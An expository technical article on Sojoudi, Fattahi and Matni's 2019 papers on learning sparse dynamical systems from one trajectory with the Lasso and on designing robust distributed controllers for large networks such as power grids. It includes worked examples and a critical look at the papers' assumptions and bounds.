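# Somayeh Sojoudi's work on learning sparse dynamical systems and distributed controllers from data

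## Controlling a large network whose dynamics are unknown

Somayeh Sojoudi is an associate professor of electrical and mechanical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the IEEE Systems Council's *Somayeh Sojoudi*, she is a 2026 Fellow of the engineering society IEEE. She earned her doctorate in control and dynamical systems from Caltech in 2013, and an older IEEE Systems Council biography describes her work in optimization, control, machine learning and power systems. She produced the two results described here with Salar Fattahi, then at Berkeley, and Nikolai Matni, who had moved from Berkeley to the University of Pennsylvania by the time of the second.

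Two papers by Fattahi, Matni and Sojoudi deal with large networks whose dynamics are unknown. *Learning Sparse Dynamical Systems from a Single Sample Trajectory* (2019), here called the estimation paper, shows how to estimate a network's equations from one recorded run. *Efficient Learning of Distributed Linear-Quadratic Controllers* (2019), here called the controller paper, uses that estimate to design a controller and proves that this controller keeps the real network stable with near-optimal performance. The estimation paper appeared at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, and the SIAM Journal on Control and Optimization published the controller paper in 2020 as *Efficient Learning of Distributed Linear-Quadratic Control Policies*.

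### A power grid as a linear system

The estimation paper uses a power grid as its example. The **state** at time t, x(t), consists of each generator's voltage angle and the rate at which that angle is changing. This rate measures how far the generator's frequency has drifted from its set value. The **input**, u(t), is the mechanical power that the operator sets for each generator. The random **disturbance**, w(t), covers everything else that affects the grid, such as customers switching equipment on and off.

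The physics comes from what power engineers call the swing equation. A generator's inertia times its acceleration, plus its damping times its frequency, equals the mechanical power coming in minus the electrical power going out. Under a standard simplification (the "DC approximation"), the electrical power that flows to each neighbour is proportional to the difference between the two voltage angles. With time cut into short steps, the whole grid then obeys

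x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t).

In this linear time-invariant system, the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and input, plus noise. With n state variables and m inputs, A is an n-by-n table of numbers and B is n-by-m. The entry in row i and column j of A is the effect of state variable j on state variable i one step later, and the same entry of B is the effect of input j on state variable i. Learning the system means estimating A and B.

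The largest grid that Fattahi and colleagues simulated has 800 generators, hence 1,600 states and 800 inputs, which gives A and B together 3.84 million entries to estimate. Most of these entries are zero, because a generator is directly affected only by the generators at the other end of its own lines. In these simulated grids no generator has more than ten neighbours, so its next frequency depends on at most 13 numbers: its own angle, frequency and input, and up to ten neighbouring angles. Because the lines form a tree, only about 5,600 entries can be nonzero, or roughly one in 690. A system like this is called sparse. The largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column is k, and most of what follows depends on k being small when n and m are large. However, the estimator is not given the positions of the nonzero entries.

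A system is stable if the effect of a disturbance dies away. For a linear system, this means that the effect after t steps is at most Cρ^t times the original disturbance, for some constants C and ρ with ρ below 1. Without any control, the grid model narrowly fails this test. Power flows depend only on the differences between voltage angles, so if every angle shifts by the same amount, the flows don't change and no force pushes the angles back.

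A simple rule fixes this. In the simulations, each generator lowers its mechanical power by 0.1 times the sum of its own angle and frequency. A rule u(t) = K₀x(t) is a stabilising controller if it makes the combined system A + BK₀ stable, even if it performs poorly in other respects.

The guarantees for learning from one run need a system that is already stable or has a stabilising controller. This seems circular, because finding such a controller would appear to require some knowledge of the system. The paper describes the assumption as mild in many applications, since engineers can often supply a crude controller from domain knowledge and earlier work gives procedures for finding one from data. That is fairly convincing for a grid that is already running, but less so for a network that nobody has yet operated.

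### The cost, and what each controller can see

Stability alone is a low bar. To compare controllers that all clear it, Fattahi and colleagues use the standard linear-quadratic cost, the long-run average of

x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t),

where Q and R are positive-definite matrices that the designer picks. The first term charges for deviations in angle and frequency, the second for the effort of correcting them. Raising R relative to Q gives a controller that tolerates larger swings in order to move the generators less. The squares mean that one deviation of size 2 costs as much as four deviations of size 1.

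If the designer knows A and B, and every part of the controller has access to the whole state, the standard solution is the linear-quadratic regulator. The best rule is u(t) = Kx(t), where K is a fixed matrix found by solving the Riccati matrix equation. Both conditions fail on a large grid. Nobody knows A and B exactly, and K is usually dense even when A and B are sparse. For the 800-generator grid, K would hold 1.28 million numbers, and each generator would need fresh measurements of all 1,600 state variables at every step.

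Real networks have many local controllers, each with its own sensors and actuators. These controllers exchange measurements over communication links with limits and delays, so at any moment they have different information. A distributed controller is a set of rules under which each local controller uses only information that could have reached it in time.

Finding the best controller with a prescribed structure, such as a distributed one, is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. In the early 2000s control theorists found a condition, quadratic invariance, under which the distributed problem becomes convex and hence solvable, and a large class of practical systems meets it. Even then, computing the distributed controller takes at least as much computation as computing the centralised one, so the condition does little to help when the difficulty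 is the size of the network. The controller paper therefore builds on system level synthesis, a later method that optimises over the closed-loop effects of disturbances and can keep each local calculation small.

Fattahi and colleagues also change the benchmark, comparing their distributed controller with an oracle controller, the best distributed controller that a designer who knew the true A and B could build under the same communication limits. A comparison with a centralised controller would be unfair because that controller uses information from the whole network.

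### One run instead of many

An experimenter can collect data from an unknown system either through many short runs, resetting the system to its starting state before each one, or through a single long run.

Many short runs are much easier to handle statistically because separate runs are independent of one another, as the standard theory of estimation assumes. They also work for unstable systems, because each run can end before the state has grown very far. But each new run requires resetting the system. The estimation paper contrasts a robotic arm, which a researcher can return to its starting position as often as the experiment requires, with a working power distribution network, which no one could realistically return to a chosen initial condition thousands of times.

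Using a single run avoids resets but creates two problems. First, each state depends on the one before, so the data points are not independent of each other, and the measurements depend on the noise. The usual accuracy results for sparse estimation therefore do not automatically apply. Second, the system may be unstable. Even ordinary least squares, which chooses A and B to minimise the squared prediction errors, can then fail to converge to the correct values, however long the run. An unstable system may also reach a dangerous state before the experimenter has enough data. This is why a stabilising controller is required from the start.

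### Why the authors want guarantees

In the introduction to the controller paper, Fattahi, Matni and Sojoudi explain why good average performance is not enough for them. Many of the intended applications are safety-critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport networks, where a failure "could be catastrophic", with social and economic losses and possibly human ones. According to the estimation paper, anyone who puts a learned model inside a safety-critical control loop therefore has to state how wrong the model might be, because the controller cannot otherwise allow for the error.

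In the abstract of a later talk at Georgia Tech, Matni (2023) called it "an open problem" to design autonomous systems that are at once high-performing, adaptive and provably safe, and argued for combining robust control with machine learning to do so.

Sojoudi's later work on grids includes using learning to protect them. In *Powerful Protection*, an article in the 2023–24 report of the research funder UCNI, Colwell describes her project with the Berkeley engineer Javad Lavaei on defending the US grid against cyber threats. Lavaei claims in the article that better tools for spotting anomalies could have averted both the 2018 Camp Fire in California and the 2019 Manhattan blackout. These tools detect problems rather than control the grid, so the project is related to the 2019 papers but does not extend them. UCNI also reports a $600,000 Army Research Office grant for the pair to continue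 their research on networks.

### The recipe for a system without structure

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania, Matni and colleagues, 2017) is an immediate predecessor of this approach of measuring the model's error and then designing around it. It developed Coarse-ID control for a single centralised controller with no restriction on the information it can use. Matni also co-wrote the two later papers.

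The method first excites the unknown system with random inputs over repeated runs. Least squares then gives estimates Â and B̂, with bounds ε_A and ε_B on how far they are likely to be from the true matrices. Finally, the method chooses a controller that works for every pair of matrices within those bounds, by minimising the worst cost any pair could produce.

A controller that is optimal for the estimates Â and B̂ can make the true system unstable, as an example with one state and one input shows. Suppose the estimated model is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), and the design objective penalizes control effort very heavily. The optimal rule for this model is about u = −0.37x, which multiplies the state by 0.83 at each step, so disturbances fade. But if the input has only half the estimated effect, the same rule multiplies the state by about 1.015, and the state grows without limit. A firmer rule,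 u = −0.6x, performs worse by that objective on the estimated model, but it keeps the multiplier between 0.3 and 0.9 whenever the true effect of the input is 0.5 to 1.5 times the estimate. The robust design accepts worse performance on the estimated model in exchange for stability over the whole range.

With matrices in place of single numbers, the worst-case problem is not convex, and nobody can solve it directly. Dean and colleagues replaced it with a more cautious problem that a computer can solve. It sets a cap γ, below 1, on how strongly the model error can feed back through the controlled system, and multiplies the objective by 1/(1−γ) to account for the uncertainty. If the true error is within the bounds, the resulting controller provably stabilises the real system.

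The number of runs has to grow in proportion to n + m, roughly because each row of A and the matching row of B together contain n + m unknowns. Each observed step supplies one equation per row, so least squares has no unique solution with fewer than n + m steps. Beyond that point, the model error falls as one over the square root of the number of runs. Once the errors ε_A and ε_B are small enough, the cost gap, which is the extra cost relative to the optimal controller for the true system, is at most proportional to their sum. Halving the guaranteed gap therefore takes about four times as many runs.

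This is a very good trade-off for a robot with a dozen states. But the 800-generator grid has n + m = 2,400, so the method needs thousands of runs, with a reset before each, and it does not exploit the fact that nearly all the unknowns are zero.

Besides the need for data, another obstacle is that the bound on the cost gap holds only without sparsity constraints on the closed-loop behaviour, as Fattahi and colleagues point out. This excludes the local controllers that a grid needs. The computation also becomes unmanageable as the network grows. The method tracks the effect of a disturbance for L steps, and its solving time grows as L(n + m) to the power 6.5, so doubling the size of the network multiplies the time by about 90.

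The two 2019 papers follow the plan of Dean and colleagues but adapt each part to sparse networks. The estimation paper replaces least squares with the Lasso, which adds a penalty that sets many coefficients exactly to zero. The amount of data this method needs grows only with the logarithm of n + m if k and the system's other constants stay fixed. The controller paper replaces the single large optimisation with many small ones, whose size depends on k and L but not on n.

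## Estimating a sparse model from one trajectory

The data are a single run of T steps. From it, Fattahi and colleagues choose the Â and B̂ that minimise

(1/2T) Σ ‖x(t+1) − Ax(t) − Bu(t)‖² + λ(‖A‖₁ + ‖B‖₁),

where the sum runs over the T steps and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of all the entries of a matrix. The first term is the squared prediction error; minimising it alone would be ordinary least squares. The second is the Lasso penalty, and the number λ sets its weight.

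A case with one unknown shows why the Lasso produces exact zeros. If the variable has variance 1, the Lasso moves its least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ = 0.05, a coefficient of 0.03 becomes 0 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.85. So λ has to be large enough to set coefficients that come from noise alone to zero, and small enough to keep the real ones nonzero.

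The problem splits into n smaller ones, one for each state variable, because each row of A and B affects the prediction of only one variable. A computer can solve the smaller problems in parallel.

### Why the input needs added noise

A stabilising controller by itself produces poor data for estimating A and B. If the rule is u(t) = x(t), then Ax(t) + Bu(t) equals (A + B)x(t), and the data carry information only about the sum A + B. Suppose a system has one state and one input, and the sum is 0.8. Then A = 0.8 with B = 0, A = 0.4 with B = 0.4, and A = 0 with B = 0.8 all make the same predictions and incur the same penalty, so a longer run can't distinguish them. If a stable system runs with no input, the data carry no information about B.

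Fattahi and colleagues therefore set u(t) = K₀x(t) + v(t), where K₀ is the stabilising rule and v(t) is fresh random noise that the experimenter adds at every step. Most earlier results assumed Gaussian noise, which is unbounded and could occasionally push a real system into a dangerous state. The estimation paper allows any sub-Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are at least as rare as those of some Gaussian. This includes all bounded noise, so a grid operator can keep the added noise within fixed limits.

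### Why the usual Lasso theory fails

For ordinary regression, statisticians had already proved that the number of observations the Lasso needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns. Their proofs assume that the explanatory variables are independent of the noise. Data from a single run violate this assumption because the state x(5) contains w(4), a transformed copy of w(3), and so on back to the start. This kind of dependence can make the Lasso converge to the wrong answer.

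Fattahi and Sojoudi (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Sparse System Identification Problem*, avoided the difficulty by using many separate runs and keeping only the last step of each. The final disturbance is then independent of everything before it. But each run yields only one data point, however long it is.

For a single run, the proof has to control the dependence between samples directly. It tracks two quantities for each state variable j. The first is the gradient of the prediction error at the true parameters, G = XᵀW_j/T, where X is the table of recorded states and inputs and W_j is the disturbance to variable j. Each entry of G is a chance correlation between one recorded variable and the noise. The second is the Hessian, M = XᵀX/T, which is the sample covariance of the states and inputs. A lemma from earlier work shows that the Lasso finds the right zero pattern if the entries of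 G are small relative to λ, λ is small relative to the real effects, and M is close to its long-run value M*.

Unrolling the dynamics turns every state into a weighted sum of past disturbances and past input noise. Every entry of G and M multiplies two such sums together, so it is a quadratic form zᵀRz, where z stacks up all the noise terms and R is a fixed matrix. The entries of z are independent even though the states are not. This is the setting of the Hanson–Wright inequality, which bounds the probability that a quadratic form in independent sub-Gaussian variables lands far from its mean. The resulting bounds are

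P(|G_i| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−c₄(1−ρ)²Tε² / C²η⁴)

P(|M_ij − M*_ij| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−c₅(1−ρ)⁴Tε² / C⁴η⁴),

where η measures the size of the noise, C and ρ describe how fast disturbances fade under K₀, and c₄ and c₅ are fixed constants. The logarithm in the final result comes from here. The proof needs all the entries to behave at once, so it adds up their failure probabilities. Each of these shrinks exponentially in T, and T therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of entries.

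### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 1 has four assumptions about M*, the long-run covariance matrix of the states and inputs, and 𝒜_j, the set of variables that directly affect state variable j.

**A1 (mutual incoherence)** requires ‖M*_{i𝒜_j}(M*_{𝒜_j𝒜_j})⁻¹‖₁ ≤ 1 − γ for every variable i outside 𝒜_j, with γ between 0 and 1. This means that when the irrelevant variable i is regressed on the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to less than 1. To see why, suppose that x₁ + x₂ drives some state, while an irrelevant variable x₃ is almost equal to 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂, so the coefficients add up to 1.2. Using x₃ with a coefficient of 1.67 gives nearly the same predictions as using x₁ and x₂ with coefficients of 1, but the penalty falls from 2λ to 1.67λ, so the Lasso selects the wrong variable.

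**Assumption A2 (bounded eigenvalue)** requires the smallest eigenvalue of M*_{𝒜_j𝒜_j} to be at least C_min > 0, so no relevant variable is a linear combination of the others. The added input noise makes this possible for the inputs.

**A3, bounded inverse.** The absolute entries in any row of (M*_{𝒜_j𝒜_j})⁻¹ sum to at most D_max.

**A4 (nonzero gap)** requires every nonzero effect to be at least Ψ_min in size, since no finite run can distinguish an arbitrarily weak effect from zero. The preprint of the estimation paper has a weaker condition, min_j max_{i∈𝒜_j} |Ψ_ij| ≥ Ψ_min, where Ψ_ij is the effect of variable i on state variable j. This restricts only the strongest effect on each state variable. The "max" is almost certainly a slip for "min". The preprint of the controller paper repeats the "max", but Fattahi and colleagues describe the condition there as a gap between the zero and nonzero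 entries, which only "min" would ensure.

The theorem also assumes that the run starts from the system's long-run distribution. This is a mild condition, because a stable system approaches that distribution exponentially fast. Now let k be at least 2 and set

λ = c₁ · C/(1−ρ) · η²/γ · √(log((n+m)/δ)/T)

T ≥ c₂ · C⁴/(1−ρ)⁴ · D_max²/(γ²C_min²Ψ_min²) · k² log((n+m)/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the Lasso problem then has a unique solution, its zeros are in exactly the right places, and no entry is wrong by more than

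c₃ · C/(1−ρ) · D_max η²/γ · √(log((n+m)/δ)/T).

If the other constants stay fixed, increasing the number of generators from 100 to 800 raises the required T by about 20% (for δ = 0.01), while the minimum T for least squares rises eightfold. Halving the error bound takes four times as many steps.

The theorem describes how the required recording time scales, but an operator cannot use it to calculate how long to record. Fattahi and colleagues leave c₁, c₂ and c₃ unspecified, and the formulas for λ and T contain γ, C_min and other properties of the system that nobody knows before estimating it.

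One step of the printed proof also seems to lose a factor of k². The recovery lemma limits the combined error of up to k entries in a row of M to a constant divided by √k. Each entry must then be accurate to within a constant divided by k√k, which requires T proportional to k³. The proof instead applies the limit for the whole row to each entry separately, and so requires a smaller T. If this reading is right, the theorem holds with k³ in place of k², which is 13 times larger for a grid with k = 13. The logarithmic dependence on n + m is unchanged.

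### Systems that settle slowly

The factor 1/(1−ρ)⁴ is the most worrying part of the bound, because moving ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the required T by 625. Fattahi and colleagues interpret C/(1−ρ) as a measure of how strongly states at different times depend on one another. When disturbances linger, successive states contain much of the same information.

However, Fattahi and colleagues point out that recent theory for least squares finds the opposite, that a large ρ improves accuracy. This makes intuitive sense in a system with one state, no input and disturbance variance σ². The variance of the state is σ²/(1−ρ²), which rises from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ² as ρ goes from 0.5 to 0.9. The new noise at each step stays the same, so the signal grows relative to the noise. The researchers leave open whether the penalty for slow systems is real or comes from their method of proof.

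The paper's simulations suggest that much of the theorem's sample requirement comes from the proof. The paper does not report ρ for the simulated grids, but it can be estimated roughly. With inertia and damping in the middle of the simulated ranges, a shift of all the voltage angles together shrinks only to about 0.92 of its size at each step under the stabilising rule. So ρ is at least about 0.92, and 1/(1−ρ)⁴ is above 20,000. Even with c₂ set to 1 and all the other constants at their most favourable values, the theorem would require tens of millions of steps for k = 13, whereas the simulations used hundreds or thousands.

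### The power-grid simulation

Fattahi and colleagues tested the estimator on randomly generated grids with 100, 200, 400 and 800 generators, averaging over 10 trials. They drew the line strengths from [0.5, 1], the inertias from [1, 2] and the damping coefficients from [0.5, 1.5], and used time steps of 0.1. The effect of one generator's angle on a neighbour's frequency was therefore between 0.025 and 0.1 per step, while the random disturbance had a standard deviation of 0.1. The input noise had a variance of 0.05. They set λ = √(0.03 log(n+m)/T) without tuning it to each grid.

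They measure success by the mismatch, the number of entries that are zero in the estimate but not in the true system, or the reverse. They report the relative learning time, T divided by n + m, at which the mismatch falls to 0.1% of all entries. The last three columns below are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in it.

| Generators | n + m | Entries in A and B | Relative learning time | Steps T | Mismatch if the estimate is all zeros | Mismatch if only the lines are missing |
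|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 60,000 | 3.83 | 1,149 | 1.16% | 0.33% |
| 200 | 600 | 240,000 | 1.42 | 852 | 0.58% | 0.17% |
| 400 | 1,200 | 960,000 | 0.50 | 600 | 0.29% | 0.083% |
| 800 | 2,400 | 3,840,000 | 0.16 | 384 | 0.146% | 0.042% |

With 800 generators, the method estimates 3.84 million unknowns from about 384 steps, whereas least squares would need at least 2,400. However, the number of steps falls as the grid grows, which is odd because under the theorem it should rise slowly.

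The 0.1% target explains this, because it becomes easier to meet as the grid grows and the share of nonzero entries shrinks. With 800 generators, only about 5,600 entries are nonzero, so an estimate of all zeros already has a mismatch of 0.146%. At 400 and 800 generators, an estimate that got every generator's own dynamics right but missed every power line would easily meet the target. The Lasso may have found the lines, but the relative learning times are weak evidence that it did, and finding them is much of the point of the method. Fattahi and colleagues note that the number of wrong entries does take longer to become small in larger grids.

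The Lasso pulls the values of real coefficients towards zero, so Fattahi and colleagues also tried using it only to decide which entries are nonzero, then refitting those entries by least squares. On the 200-generator grid, this reduced the average error by a factor of 1.91. Refitting may not improve the theoretical rate, but it removes most of the shrinkage with very little extra computation.

They also checked how often mutual incoherence fails. Of 360 generated grids, 32 violated it, but this had little effect on accuracy. In a separate set of 2,000 grids with 200 generators, 5.15% violated it. All of these grids are random trees, though, and real transmission networks contain loops.

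### Is mutual incoherence necessary?

Fattahi and colleagues argue that some condition of this kind is unavoidable for methods that look for sparse solutions. They consider an estimator that is given the exact disturbances and searches for the sparsest A and B that reproduce the data. A classical result guarantees a unique answer if each state depends on fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) variables, where μ is the largest correlation between any two recorded variables. If a state depends on 13 variables, this guarantee requires μ to be below 0.04. The bound is tight because some problems beyond it have several equally sparse answers.

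Once the run has at least n + m steps and noise reaches every state and input, the imagined estimator has as many independent equations as unknowns, so it has exactly one solution, however strongly the variables correlate. The argument therefore applies to runs shorter than n + m steps. Sparsity is most useful for those runs, but the paper presents the limit as holding for runs of any length.

*Symmetric Linear Dynamical Systems are Learnable from Few Observations* (Vu, Lokhov and Vuffray, 2025) shows that a short run can be enough without incoherence or sparsity if the system has no inputs and A is symmetric, so that each variable affects another exactly as strongly as the other affects it. The estimator subtracts the covariance between states three steps apart from the covariance between states one step apart. For symmetric A, the difference converges to σ²A, where σ² is the variance of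 the disturbance, so no matrix inversion or penalty is necessary. A number of steps proportional to log n is enough to estimate every entry to a fixed accuracy, even if A is dense. The bound contains the same factor 1/(1−ρ)⁴.

Symmetry is a strong requirement, and the power grid does not meet it because a higher frequency raises a generator's angle, while a higher angle lowers its frequency. For such systems, the Lasso result is still the relevant one.

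### What was new in 2019

The closest predecessor is *Learning Networks of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2010) by José Pereira, Morteza Ibrahimi and Andrea Montanari, which supplied the recovery lemma in the proof. It too used the Lasso on a single run and needed a length that grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. According to Fattahi and colleagues, it covered only systems with Gaussian noise and no inputs, and it guaranteed recovery of the zero pattern but did not bound the error in the values. It also required A + BK₀ to shrink every state vector at every step, which is much stricter than stability. The simulated grid does not meet this condition. The row for each angle has entries of 1 and 0.1, so some state vectors grow by at least 0.5% in one step before they eventually decay.

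The comparison with Fattahi and Sojoudi's method, which uses many runs, is more mixed. The estimation paper gives their requirement as proportional to k log(n+m) runs, which grows more slowly with k than its own k². The journal version, *Sample Complexity of Block-Sparse System Identification Problem* (Fattahi and Sojoudi, 2021), gives k² for the guarantee on individual entries. For unstable systems, their bound can grow exponentially with the length of each run. But their method can use known block structure. In a grid, the entries that link two generators form a block, and the estimator penalises the largest entry of each block, so that it keeps or drops the link as a whole.

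Statisticians had also studied the Lasso for autoregressions, which predict a time series from its own past. The estimation paper doesn't cite this work. Nardi and Rinaldo (2011) analysed a single variable, letting the number of past values that can affect it grow with the length of the series. Basu and Michailidis (2015) studied vector autoregressions, which have many variables and follow the same equations as here without the input. They proved error bounds for a broad class of stable Gaussian processes observed as a single time series, also without requiring A to shrink every vector. Fattahi and colleagues were therefore not the first to study learning a large sparse system from one time series, but they added inputs under feedback, noise that need not be Gaussian, and a guarantee on both the zero pattern and the largest error.

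These Lasso guarantees assume that the experimenter can measure every state variable. Fattahi (2020) later dropped this assumption in *Learning Partially Observed Linear Dynamical Systems from Logarithmic Number of Samples*.

### When a sparse system cannot be identified

*Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) seems to contradict the whole approach. It covers equations of the form dx/dt = Ax, with no input and no noise. Earlier work had shown that almost every such system is identifiable from a single trajectory, meaning that only one A fits the data. Casolo and colleagues show that this holds for dense matrices but can fail for sparse ones.

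The simplest failure involves two variables that nothing affects. Without noise, both stay constant. If a third variable responds to them, the data reveal only their combined effect, and more observation can't separate their contributions. Each unaffected variable has a row of zeros in the system's matrix, and random sparse matrices often contain such rows. Casolo and colleagues derive a lower bound of about 90% on the probability that a system with 50 variables and 95% zero entries is unidentifiable. When the number of variables n is large, unidentifiability becomes almost certain once the share of zeros clearly exceeds 1 − ln(n)/n. For a network of 1,222 genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, that threshold is 99.5%, and 99.9% of the entries are zero. In their experiments, two popular estimation methods recovered the wrong connections more often as the systems became sparser, even where the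 fitted trajectories matched the data well.

The largest simulated power grid is also beyond the threshold, since about 99.8% of the entries of A are zero. The threshold assumes randomly placed zeros, which a grid does not have, but the main difference is noise. In the setting of Fattahi and colleagues, an independent disturbance hits every state variable at every step, and the experimenter perturbs every input. Two variables that would otherwise stay constant now vary separately, so their effects can be distinguished. Casolo and colleagues say that systems with random disturbances often have stronger guarantees for this reason.

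The two results are therefore compatible, but the 2019 guarantee depends heavily on the noise. If some part of the network is barely disturbed, or the operator can add only tiny perturbations to some inputs, C_min becomes small. The required run length grows as 1/C_min², so halving C_min quadruples it.

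## Designing a distributed controller that tolerates model error

The Lasso estimates Â and B̂ are close to the true A and B but not exact, so in the controller paper, Fattahi and colleagues look for a distributed controller that stabilises every system within a stated distance of the estimates.

### Choosing the responses first

In system level synthesis, the designer first chooses how the controlled system should react to disturbances, then derives the controller from that choice. This reverses the usual order of control design. *System Level Synthesis* (Anderson, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) surveys the method.

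Take a system with one state, a = 1.1, b = 1 and the rule u = −0.6x, which together multiply the state by 0.5 at each step. A disturbance of size 1 produces the states 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the inputs −0.6, −0.3, −0.15 and so on. These two sequences are the system responses. In a network they become sequences of matrices. The entry of Φ_x(t) in row i and column j is the value of state variable i, t steps after a disturbance of size 1 hits state variable j, and Φ_u(t) describes the inputs in the same way. Both have to obey the dynamics:

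Φ_x(1) = I,  Φ_x(t+1) = AΦ_x(t) + BΦ_u(t).

Conversely, any responses that satisfy these equations and decay to zero come from some stabilising controller. The equations are linear in Φ_x and Φ_u, and the cost is a weighted sum of their squared entries, so the problem is convex. Optimising over a fixed rule u = Kx directly is much harder, because Φ_x(t) then equals (A + BK)^(t−1), so the cost contains high powers of K and is not convex in K.

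To run the controller, each part of the network predicts its next state, subtracts the prediction from the measurement, and treats the difference as an estimate ŵ of the disturbance. The inputs are then

u(t) = Φ_u(1)ŵ(t−1) + Φ_u(2)ŵ(t−2) + …

Locality and delay constraints can now be written as zeros in the responses. If column j of the responses is zero outside a small neighbourhood of j, no controller outside that neighbourhood needs information about disturbances at j. If a message takes three steps to reach controller i, the corresponding entries of Φ_u are zero until the message can arrive. Anderson and colleagues show that any structure in the responses carries over to a controller implemented this way. Quadratic invariance, the older condition, instead restricts the direct map from measurements to inputs. In a network where every part eventually affects every other, it can't give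 a convex description of controllers that use only local measurements.

### The robust stability test

Suppose an operator runs a controller designed for Â and B̂ on the true system. The predictions now miss because of the disturbance and also because the model is wrong. With Δ_A = Â − A and Δ_B = B̂ − B,

ŵ = w − (Δ_A x + Δ_B u).

But x and u are themselves responses to ŵ. Substituting them gives ŵ = w − Δŵ, where

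Δ = Δ_AΦ_x + Δ_BΦ_u.

Every misprediction therefore changes the inputs and states, which causes further mispredictions. The gain of Δ is the largest factor by which it can amplify the overall size of a signal. If the gain is below 1, each round of mispredictions is smaller than the last. They add up to at most 1/(1 − gain) times the original disturbance, so the real system is stable. The same factor limits how much the cost can rise.

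In the one-state example, the responses halve at each step, so they add up to 2. If a and b may each be wrong by up to 0.1, the gain is at most (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1) × 2 = 0.32, which is safe. The worst true system has a = 1.2 and b = 0.9, and the rule multiplies its state by 0.66 at each step. With errors of up to 0.4, the gain can reach 1.28. The worst true system then has a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, and the rule multiplies its state by 1.14 at each step, so the state grows without limit.

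In this example, the test is exact for the worst case, because the gain and the multiplier both reach 1 at an error of 0.3125. It can still reject a stable system. If a is 0.7 and b is 1.4, the errors are again 0.4 and the gain is 1.28, but the multiplier is −0.14 and disturbances fade faster than the model predicts.

The cost bound is looser. With a gain of 0.32, the cost can rise by up to 47%, compared with at most 15% when state and input are weighted equally. These figures, like all cost gaps in the controller paper, refer to the square root of the linear-quadratic cost, so a 10% gap corresponds to a 21% gap in the quadratic cost itself.

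Model error also weakens locality. The true response is Φ_x(I + Δ)⁻¹, which generally lacks the zeros of Φ_x, so disturbances spread somewhat beyond their neighbourhoods. The controller still uses only local information, because its structure depends on Φ_x and Φ_u alone.

### From one large problem to many small ones

Like Dean and colleagues, Fattahi and colleagues replace the worst-case problem with a more cautious one that caps the gain at γ. It keeps only the first L steps of the responses and minimises

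1/(1−γ) · √( Σ ‖Q^½Φ_x(t)‖² + ‖R^½Φ_u(t)‖² ),

where the sum runs from t = 1 to L and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. The constraints are

- Φ_x(1) = I + V(0)
- Φ_x(t+1) = ÂΦ_x(t) + B̂Φ_u(t) + V(t), with Φ_x(L+1) = 0
- in each column j, ε̄ times the sum of absolute entries of Φ_x and Φ_u is at most αγ/√k_φ
- in each column j, the sum of absolute entries of V is at most (1−α)γ/√k_v
- the zero patterns for locality and delay.

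Here ε̄ is an upper bound on the model error, measured as the larger of the spectral norms of Δ_A and Δ_B. The numbers k_φ and k_v count the nonzero entries per row or column in the responses and in V. (The preprint prints k_v without the square root, but its proof uses the root.)

The V terms are slack that allows a small remainder, since few responses reach exactly zero after L steps. In the one-state example with L = 4, the state after the last step would be 0.0625, so V(4) = −0.0625 makes the equation hold. The remainder has the same effect as model error and uses part of the same allowance. With errors of 0.1 in a and b, the model error contributes 0.30 and the remainder 0.06, and together they are still far below 1. The parameter α divides the allowance between the two.

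Limits on column sums are stricter than a direct limit on the gain, which explains the factors of √k. Their advantage is that each column sum depends only on the response to a disturbance at one state variable, while the gain depends on all the columns at once. For a fixed γ, the problem therefore separates into n quadratic programs, each of which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. The number of variables in each program is proportional to Lk², however large the network is.

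The cost is the product of a square-root term and the factor 1/(1−γ), which are linked only by γ. A larger γ loosens the constraints and lowers the square-root term, but it raises 1/(1−γ). Fattahi and colleagues prove that the product has a single minimum and no flat stretches, so a golden-section search can find the minimum. The search compares the cost at two points inside an interval, discards the end beyond the worse point, and repeats. Each round shrinks the interval to 62% of its length, so 15 rounds locate γ to within 0.001, where an evenly spaced grid would need about 1,000 points.

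The total running time is at most proportional to L^3.5 k⁷ n log n, ignoring factors for numerical accuracy. Doubling the number of states, n, slightly more than doubles this bound, while doubling k multiplies it by 128. With one processor per column, the time hardly depends on n.

### How much the controller costs

Theorem 3 compares this controller with the oracle controller. Let C⋆ and ρ⋆ describe how fast the oracle's responses die away, so that no entry exceeds C⋆ρ⋆^t after t steps, and let S be the sum of the largest absolute entries of A and B. If Â and B̂ have exactly the same zero pattern as A and B, ε̄ is small enough and L is long enough, the controller stabilises the true system and its relative cost gap is at most

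(16/min{α, 1−α}) · C⋆ρ⋆/(1−ρ⋆) · k²ε̄ + (2√2/(1−α)) · S C⋆k²ρ⋆^L.

The first term is linear in the model error. The second comes from cutting off the responses after L steps and shrinks exponentially as L grows. Neither depends on n if the constants stay fixed.

The proof shows that the oracle's responses, cut off at step L, satisfy all the constraints of the cautious problem, so the solution to that problem must be at least as good. The exact zero pattern matters because V has to account for the mismatch between the oracle's responses and the estimated dynamics, and the pattern of V comes from Â and B̂. If the Lasso misses a power line, V may be forced to zero where the oracle's responses require a nonzero value.

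That condition is demanding, since even the target of 0.1% mismatch in the 800-generator simulation of the estimator allows 3,840 wrong entries. The proof of stability requires less: it holds for any solution of the cautious problem, as long as ε̄ bounds the error in A and B together.

"Small enough" is also very strict. The theorem requires

ε̄ < (1−ρ⋆) min{α, 1−α} / (32 C⋆ρ⋆k²).

If α and ρ⋆ are 0.5, C⋆ is 1 and k is 4, the model error must be below 0.001. At that limit, the first term of the gap is still 50%.

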